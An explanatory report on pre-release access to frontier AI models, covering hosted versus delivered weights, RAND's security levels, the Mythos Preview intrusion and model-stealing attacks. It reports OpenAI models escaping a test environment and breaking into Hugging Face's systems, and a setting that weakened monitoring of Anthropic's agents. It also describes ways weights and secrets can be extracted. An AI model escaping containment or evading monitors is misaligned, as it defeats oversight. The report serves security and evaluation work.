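# Sharing AI Models Before Launch: How Partners, Testers and Evaluators Get Access and How the Weights Can Leak

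## What is shared before a model launches, and what does it mean for weights to be exposed?

Before an AI company launches a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day), it often lets a few outsiders use it. These include companies that plan to build on the model, government bodies that test it for dangerous abilities, and independent evaluators who check the developer's claims about it. An outsider may only be able to send the model questions over a network, or may receive the model itself as a set of files. Anyone who copies the files can keep running the model without the developer.

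### Weights, and why a copy is enough

Those files hold the model's weights. A language model turns text into numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers that the layers use in this arithmetic. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts the next token well.

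The research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), largely on grounds of cost, that weights deserve more protection than any other part of an AI system. Producing them takes chips, data and a lot of expertise. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use them, hardware to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. That plan is small, many employees know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

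A thief can also use the model without the developer's supervision. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can't do either with a copy on someone else's machines. Some safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are trained into the weights, but these don't help much. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever holds the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

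The sheer size of the files gives some protection, though less than one might hope. Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits:

- 1 trillion weights × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A fully used 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves the whole model in about 13 minutes. Storing each weight in 16 bits doubles that time. At the original model size, a link a tenth as fast takes a little over two hours.

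Defenders can use the same arithmetic to slow a theft. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 250 kilobits per second, copying the terabyte would take about a year. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims for this kind of delay, stretching covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about capping output. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A network cap can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so serious plans for protecting them also cover doors, guards and staff.

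### From training to launch

After training a model, the developer tunes it, tests it internally, gives some outsiders access, and then decides whether to launch it and with which safeguards. By then, the weights can already exist in several places. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and "on-premises" use, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to become less common.

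The pre-release window opens when the first outsider uses the model and closes at general launch. For evaluators it can be very short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements ranging from no early access to more than 20 business days, and notes that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

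Each group of outsiders has its own reason for wanting to be early:

- Early-access customers want time to build products, give feedback or repair their own systems; Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to 40 large technology firms so that they could fix security holes before attackers found them.
- Government testing bodies want warning of new risks while there is still time to prepare. The main ones here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
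- Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, want to find dangerous abilities before the launch decision, so that the public need not rely on companies "checking their own homework", in the words of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Where the weights sit, and how much a tester can see

With hosted access, outsiders use the model over a network while the weights stay on machines that the developer or its chosen host controls. With delivered weights, the recipient gets a copy on machines it controls.

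A separate set of terms describes how far a tester can see into the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed them from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Under black-box access, the tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each token. White-box access gives the tester full access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and lets the tester train the model further. Charnock and colleagues sometimes include the model's written reasoning under black-box access, but it fits better under grey-box because it partly shows how the model reached its answer.

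A hosted model can give testers more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can indirectly run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this allows every technical test that full white-box access allows, including further training. A tester who needs to study a model's internals therefore does not necessarily need the files.

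Testers with the same depth of access may also get different versions of the model. Developers sometimes supply a reduced-safeguard variant, with refusals or filters weakened or removed, because testers can't tell how much a model knows about weapons if it refuses to answer questions about them. Even a tester with only black-box access to such a variant may be using a more dangerous model than the one later released to the public.

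### Three different losses

News reports use "leak" for several events with very different consequences.

Weight theft, in which someone obtains a copy of the weights without authorization, is the most serious form of exposure. The developer can't undo it, because the thief can make more copies and run them anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. However, RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are consistent only if a leak doesn't count as theft. The distinction matters little for containing a model, since outsiders have the weights either way.

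Unauthorised use means running a hosted model without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private online chat did this with Mythos in April 2026. The developer can end such use by finding the access and cutting it off, but an intruder who has already used the model to find a flaw in somebody's software will still know about the flaw.

Leaked information, such as model names, test scores, internal documents and technical know-how, does not let the recipient run the model. It cannot be recalled once it has spread, but its value often fades. For example, a test score leaked two weeks before launch reveals something the developer was probably about to publish anyway. Technical know-how stays valuable for longer, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of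 it.

The Mythos group reportedly guessed where the model was located with help from information leaked earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup. Even when a model is only hosted, someone can partly copy its abilities through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to American models on a large scale. Cutting off access stops the imitator from collecting more answers, but the imitator keeps the model it has already trained. A developer that keeps its weights in-house therefore avoids losing the original model but can still permanently lose control of some of its abilities.

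### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use the scale from RAND's 2024 report to describe how well weights are protected. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level (SL) on the scale corresponds to one class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

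| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never laptops; a check on stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage sites; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them out |
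| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of weights even during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at that level as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

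The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters most for sharing with partners, because SL2 does not cover insiders. A partner company's employee who can log in to the machines that hold the weights is, in practice, an insider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

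RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard for certification. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously slow the most capable states. So a claim to have reached SL2 is easier to assess than a claim to have reached SL4.

RAND's June 2024 revision kept the same levels, but corrected formatting and added acknowledgements and some material on attacks. Its July 2026 work on algorithmic know-how sets out a separate, parallel scale of five levels. A preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues from March 2026 sets out detailed requirements for the top level of the original scale, in the hope that developers can reach it by 2028 or 2029. These would confine weights to isolated "enclaves" with a physical limit on outgoing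 bandwidth, the same defence as in the year-long transfer described above.

### Why every copy must meet the same level

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will go for the one that is easiest to steal. RAND warns that a less secure copy elsewhere lets someone steal the weights even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Its SL2 rules therefore apply to all copies, and its SL3 rules forbid staff from making extra ones. RAND cites a similar case at Uber, where attackers found backups of user data that the company kept in a less protected environment.

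When two sites hold the weights, the weaker one can account for most of the risk of a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights have a 1 percent chance of leaking from the developer's site in a given year and a 10 percent chance of leaking from a partner's. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or about 11 percent, despite the developer's excellent security. If the partner reduces its risk to 1 percent, the combined risk falls to about 2 percent, which is still double the risk of keeping a single copy. Matching the developer's security level is therefore the least that a recipient of delivered weights should do. Hosted access adds no second site to defend, although every new account gives an attacker another login to try.

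## Who gets the weights, and who gets only a hosted service?

Nearly every outsider who uses a frontier model before launch gets a hosted service. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Most of the deeper arrangements that developers and evaluators described in 2025 and 2026 let testers see more of a model but kept it on the developer's machines. A few arrangements put the weights on someone else's machines, but announcements tend to use the word "access" for all of these arrangements.

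### Six arrangements, by how far the weights travel

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who else could copy them | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's ordinary interface | Developer | Nobody, through the interface alone | Developer |
| A hosted interface with extra internals or a reduced-safeguard variant | Developer | Nobody directly, though some internals help a tester reconstruct parts of the model | Developer |
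| Work on the developer's premises | Developer | A visitor, if the developer's controls fail | Developer |
| Hosting by a cloud company | Developer and cloud company | The cloud company's insiders, unless encryption stops them | Either can stop the service, but the cloud company has to delete its own copy |
| A shared secure enclave | Developer, plus an encrypted copy inside the enclave | Nobody, unless the hardware or its software fails | Whoever launched the enclave |
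| A delivered copy | Developer and recipient | Recipient | Recipient |

A few accounts get early access to the ordinary interface, the one that paying customers use after launch. Users send text and get text back.

A developer can also give a hosted tester more than this, such as the probability of each token, the raw chain of thought (the model's written reasoning before filtering or summarising), or a reduced-safeguard variant. The weight files stay where they are, but the developer takes on some extra risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can work out architectural details from token probabilities, and that access to activations and gradients might help someone recover parts of the weights. A malicious tester could also use the reduced-safeguard variant to cause harm, for example to help with a cyberattack.

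In on-site testing, the tester goes to the developer's premises instead of the model being sent to the tester. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this can be safer than remote testing. A remote tester needs login credentials that work over the internet, and thieves can steal those. A visitor can work on company devices in a supervised room. But the visitor may also overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to the test, so on-site testing protects weights better than know-how.

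A cloud company that wants to sell a developer's model from launch day has to load the weights onto its own machines beforehand. Copying a terabyte takes only minutes over a fast link, but the company also has to spread the model across its chips, check that it runs correctly and repeat the job in each region it serves, so the weights may well be on its machines while evaluators are still testing the model. The developer has to trust the cloud company's staff and systems as well as its own. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that a compute provider can, in theory, see all the data its computers are processing. If the developer already trains its models on the same company's machines, hosting there adds copies but no new party to trust.

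A secure enclave is meant to remove the need for that trust by keeping the weights encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read them. Trask and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside one on Google Cloud, where it answered test questions that outside evaluators kept secret from Google. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and had released the model the year before, so this pilot was a much smaller step than sending unreleased weights to a competitor's cloud.

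Once a developer delivers a copy of the weights, it loses technical control over that copy. It can write a deletion date into the contract, but it can't switch off the recipient's machines or easily check that every copy has been deleted.

### Early-access customers

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a large group of companies early use of Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic announced the project and the model together on 7 April 2026, and withheld the model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

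About 51 organisations outside Anthropic took part, though news reports often give the number as 40. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic named 12 launch partners, counting itself, and admitted around 40 more organisations. The other 11 named partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation.

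The Next Web's reporting on the project is consistent with hosted access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, which pay for metered use of a service. The April intruders reportedly guessed the model's web address, which it would have only if it were running on a network. Hosted access would also have met the partners' needs, because they could look for software flaws using prompts and answers, without seeing the model's activations.

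This evidence doesn't rule out a copy on a partner's machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other developers' models from their own data centres. If one of them served Mythos Preview to the other participants, it would have been a host holding the weights as well as an early-access customer. The two roles need separate treatment because the weights can leak from a cloud company that runs the model, but not from a bank that only sends it prompts, where the risk is a stolen login.

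Glasswing also differed from an ordinary early-access scheme because its pre-release period had no fixed end. Ordinary early access ends at launch, perhaps three weeks after a company gets the model, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

### Government bodies and independent evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what access the company gives outside testers. By default, they get models that OpenAI intends to release or that are ready for production, with deeper access where a test requires it. Testers have used early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it was finished. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology have tested models with and without safety mitigations, and several others have read the raw chain of thought. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also gave a panel of specialists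 a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and asked them to try their own biological scenarios on it.

The same groups tend to appear in each round of testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said third-party assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Access to both helps testers because later training may add something that an early checkpoint lacks, and little time is left to influence the launch once the launch candidate is ready.

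OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. To find out how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm, OpenAI ran that training itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. The reason it gave was that experiments on that scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. A copy of the weights would therefore not have been enough for most evaluators to repeat the work.

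Evaluators are often shorter on time than on depth of access. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and launch a different version from the one tested.

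A hosted tester is also limited by how much use the developer or the tester's budget allows. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), cites a UK AISI test in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester with full white-box access but a small token allowance could therefore underestimate a model that a black-box tester with a large allowance would judge correctly.

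METR (2026) gives an unusually clear account of the access it received for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. METR used all of these over an API, a programming interface that reaches the model across a network. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and answered METR's questions about risk. METR's summary doesn't give the length of the access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July assessment of the same model, in which Apollo compared it with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

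According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations since GPT-5. This goes well beyond strict black-box access, because evaluators can look in the traces for signs that a model suspects a test or is deliberately underperforming, which its final answer might not reveal. METR still worried that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour better. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't check for this, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

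Some testing is no longer tied to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, again with raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases, so an outsider can use a model that the developer has no immediate plan to launch.

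### Has any outside evaluator received the weights?

In these accounts, testers query models that the developer hosts. Trask and colleagues, however, wrote in November 2026 that many evaluators require and receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests. But they also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no external evaluator has received frontier weights "in the clear" (unencrypted) to protect the integrity of a benchmark.

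The claims differ partly because they cover different people. Trask and colleagues say that copies tend to go only to evaluators with deep relationships with the model's owner, such as the owner's employees. On this reading, a developer's own safety team counts as an evaluator with direct access. The claim about benchmarks covers only external evaluators.

The purposes differ too. The high-stakes tests that Trask and colleagues list include:

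- reading information from a model's activations
- steering the model by altering its internal state
- auditing the probability it gives to each token
- re-running it offline to check that it produces the same output

Evaluators may also want a copy of the weights to keep their benchmarks secret. An evaluator who sends secret test questions through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer. If the questions then end up in training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it has seen them before. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines would prevent this, but the developer would have to hand over weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more to protect a set of test questions. Understandably, no developer is known to have agreed to this.

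Both claims can be true even if an outside evaluator has received a copy of the weights for a high-stakes safety test. Trask and colleagues don't name any such evaluator, model or test. Their team includes people from Google, Singapore's government testing body and several evaluation organisations, so they are well placed to know current practice. But they are also proposing enclaves as an alternative to handing over weights, and that proposal looks more useful if evaluators need weights and can't get them.

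Fewer tests probably require a copy of the weights than their list suggests. De facto white-box access to a hosted model would cover the tests on activations, steering and token probabilities. Offline checking is harder to replace, since its purpose is to run the model outside the developer's service. The least public information is available about classified government testing, where it remains unclear whose machines hold the weights.

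### Bringing testers inside, and testing during training

If employees get the deepest access, one way to give outside evaluators more is to treat them more like employees. Developers began to try this in 2026, partly because tests shortly before launch had missed serious problems. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

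On 22 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups run technical safety assessments while it was still training and evaluating its models. It was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no access terms. Ten days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had already named a partner, the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, so it is both a customer and an evaluator.

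OpenAI filled in some of the missing details on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of two of the projects, which are much longer than most earlier tests:

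| Evaluator and host | Length | What the evaluator can use, or could |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days | Transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, but not the model involved |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months, six people | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and relevant training data |
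| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with raw chain of thought |

Outside evaluators who work on site don't necessarily get deep access to a model. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that, during the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not query the model whose behaviour they were investigating. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR could test some of the internal monitoring systems directly. It found that changing a single setting caused the company to misclassify traffic from its own agents, which made monitoring of that traffic much less likely. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

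OpenAI's new programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

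The terms also leave some doubt about whether access to a checkpoint, which is a set of weights, means permission to run the model or possession of its files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors may receive access to "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data". For METR, the announcement specifies "sampling relevant checkpoints", which means running them and collecting their outputs. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Both arrangements are consistent with the weights staying under OpenAI's control.

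Goodfire will look furthest inside the models. Its researchers will work within OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it fits the pattern Trask and colleagues describe, in which evaluators with the closest ties to a model's owner get closest to its weights.

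## What can leak when the weights stay with the developer?

With hosted access, partners have no copy of the weights for a thief to steal. But users can still keep the model's answers, and the developer still has to control who uses the model. In April 2026, people whom Anthropic had never approved spent two weeks using a model that the company had withheld from general release.

### The Mythos Preview intrusion

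A handful of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg revealed the intrusion on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group was using the model. Most of what is publicly known about how the group got in and what it did with the model comes from the Bloomberg report.

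The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's position and guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses.

Reports differ on how much the guessed web address and the contractor's access each mattered. The Next Web emphasizes the guess. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's login credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, describes the contractor's position as only part of the explanation. If a correct guess was enough, only the secrecy of a web address protected Mythos Preview. If the group also needed the contractor's login, the likelier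 failure is that a login issued for other work also opened Mythos Preview. The login explanation fits better with Anthropic's statement, which referred to access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

The guess was reportedly based on knowledge from an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in the library to collect login credentials from anyone who installed it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. By 1 April it had become the first victim of the campaign to publicly confirm a breach, according to the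 SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a security monitoring service.

An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The reports don't mention any model weights. The samples the gang posted appeared to include Slack data, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the data revealed details of customers' secret AI projects. If Bloomberg's account is right, some of this material helped strangers find an unreleased model about a week after Mercor confirmed the breach. Anthropic could have lost that information even if its own network was perfectly secure.

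Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The trade site VKTR reported that the company had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. No later public finding appears to have settled these points.

This was unauthorised use. No one has reported a theft of weights, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the group ever had access to the weight files. The group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg's source, says the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. That was lucky, because the model can find and exploit serious software flaws.

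David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people probably had access across the companies Anthropic had admitted, and said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. He gave no evidence about China, so that claim is a guess, though it is reasonable to plan for it. His point about the number of people with access is stronger, but it doesn't quite fit this case. The reported route ran through one of Anthropic's contractors, not a Glasswing partner, so admitting fewer partners would not have closed it.

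### How quickly can a developer cut off access?

A developer can't cut off use that it hasn't noticed. The Mythos Preview group still had access two weeks after getting in, when Bloomberg published its story.

A leak on 26 November 2024 was much easier for OpenAI to notice. A group of artists with pre-launch access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a public web page that let anyone make videos through their access. They published an open letter with it, complaining that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI suspended early access after about three hours. Visitors kept the videos they had made but couldn't make more.

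The artists had permission to use Sora and shared their access with people who didn't. They did it as a public protest, which they wanted OpenAI to notice. The Discord group kept quiet, and its access lasted about a hundred times as long. Someone who shares access quietly, perhaps by lending a login to a friend, may be even harder to spot, because the traffic comes from an approved account.

Once a developer decides to cut off access, hosting the model makes that easy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an extreme case, unrelated to the Discord group. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said that to be sure of complying,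 it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer, so American customers lost access too.

### Could someone download a model through its answers?

Users of a hosted model receive a stream of text. Suppose that the model writes 100 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, which is much faster than anyone reads. That makes 400 bytes a second. If someone could somehow use this stream to carry a one-terabyte set of weights, the transfer would take most of a lifetime:

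- 1 trillion bytes ÷ 400 bytes per second = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years

The 10-gigabit data-centre link that moves the same model in 13 minutes is about 3 million times faster than a session running at 400 bytes a second. In two weeks of non-stop use at that rate, the Mythos Preview group could have received about 480 megabytes per session, or roughly 0.05% of a terabyte.

The 79-year figure offers little comfort because it assumes a single session and an interface that returns only text. A service runs many sessions at once, and with 10,000 in parallel, the same calculation gives about three days. An interface can also return more than text. Before choosing each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. An interface that returned all of those scores, at 4 bytes each, would send 400,000 bytes per token instead of 4. At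 100 tokens a second, one session would then send a terabyte in about seven hours.

A more basic problem with the example is that the answers aren't pieces of the weights. A model uses its weights to compute an answer, but it can't look them up and recite them when a user asks. The 79-year figure would instead apply to someone who had already broken into the developer's servers and was hiding the weights in outgoing text. That thief could use the whole service's traffic, so the three-day figure would be closer to the truth.

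An outsider who can only query a model has to infer its weights from its outputs. Researchers have recovered the last layer this way for less than the cost of a restaurant meal, but nobody has shown how to do it for most of a model.

### The layer that researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary interface, with queries that cost under $20. The team, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and OpenAI, had OpenAI's permission. OpenAI helped confirm that the method worked, and the researchers then deleted the data.

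The method depends on a mismatch of sizes. Near the end of its computation, a model has boiled the input down to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer turns this short list into the long list of scores, one for each token. In symbols:

- scores = W × hidden state

Here W is the grid of weights that makes up the final layer. Babbage's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than there are tokens to score.

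Carlini and colleagues used complete lists of scores to recover the size of the hidden state, and W itself up to a fixed scrambling that queries alone can't undo. The method is like watching tens of thousands of lamps controlled by a lighting desk with 2,048 sliders. The lamps can make a huge number of patterns, but only 2,048 of them are independent, and the rest are mixtures of those. Someone who watches the lamps for long enough can count the sliders without seeing the desk, and can work out a good deal about the wiring. In the same way, after slightly more than 2,048 complete lists of scores, every new list is a mixture of earlier ones, which reveals the size of the hidden state.

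The team first checked the method on six open models, for which the right answers are public. For five of them, its estimate of the hidden state's size was off by at most one. For the small version of GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the team found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The recovered layers were 100 to 500 times closer to the real ones than random weights would be.

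The team found the size of the hidden state in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable model, for under $200. It estimated that extracting the whole layer would have cost less than $2,000, but did not do so.

The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, and the share is smaller in larger models. The open model LLaMA 7B has 7 billion weights, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its final layer therefore has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million weights, which is about 2 percent of the total. For LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4 percent. The final layer alone is not enough to run a model, but it reveals the model's width, which often correlates with its total size. Developers treat both as secrets.

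The same approach probably would not work through the rest of the model, layer by layer, according to the researchers' companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The method works because the model's final step is plain multiplication. Earlier layers include other kinds of steps, and even one of these breaks the method. The researchers left open the possibility that a different attack could go further.

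According to the post, the researchers thought of the method in 2020, saw in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, and warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited users' ability to combine two options, one that reports token probabilities and one that lets users make particular tokens more or less likely. This made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the second option, so its models were not vulnerable.

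*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a defence that adds structured disturbances to the scores, so that an attacker who counts independent patterns gets the wrong number. In *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 120 studies, Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude from the 2024 episode that the interface's design directly determines how well a developer can keep a model confidential.

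Developers took options away from the public partly to stop this kind of attack, but evaluators who want grey-box access are asking for token probabilities back. A trusted tester may therefore be better placed to recover the last layer of an unreleased model than any paying customer will be after launch. That risk seems tolerable when the layer holds 2 percent of the weights or less, but it would seem less so if someone found a way to recover the rest.

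### What else queries give away

A company quietly testing a new model behind an existing product might reveal the change through the model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy from eight exchanges, even when the model sits behind somebody else's application. An unreleased model would not be among the known versions, but other work in the survey shows that token probabilities can reveal when a provider has updated a model.

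Users have also gotten models to repeat their hidden instructions and passages of their training data. In one attack, ChatGPT produced training data at about 150 times its normal rate.

An evaluator's own secrets, such as its test questions, can also leak. Services often cache their processing of the start of a prompt so that they can respond faster to later prompts that start the same way. When customers share a cache, one customer can time the responses to check guesses about what another has asked. In late 2024, according to the survey, researchers examined 17 commercial providers and found this caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. Eavesdroppers can learn about conversations without even having an account. One team measured the sizes of encrypted packets as a chatbot streamed its replies, and used them to reconstruct 29 percent of the responses and identify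 the topic of 55 percent. Even the topic of a government tester's conversation with an unreleased model could be sensitive. A separate service for testers would prevent leaks through a cache shared with other customers, but it would not stop eavesdropping.

### Distillation copies the behaviour

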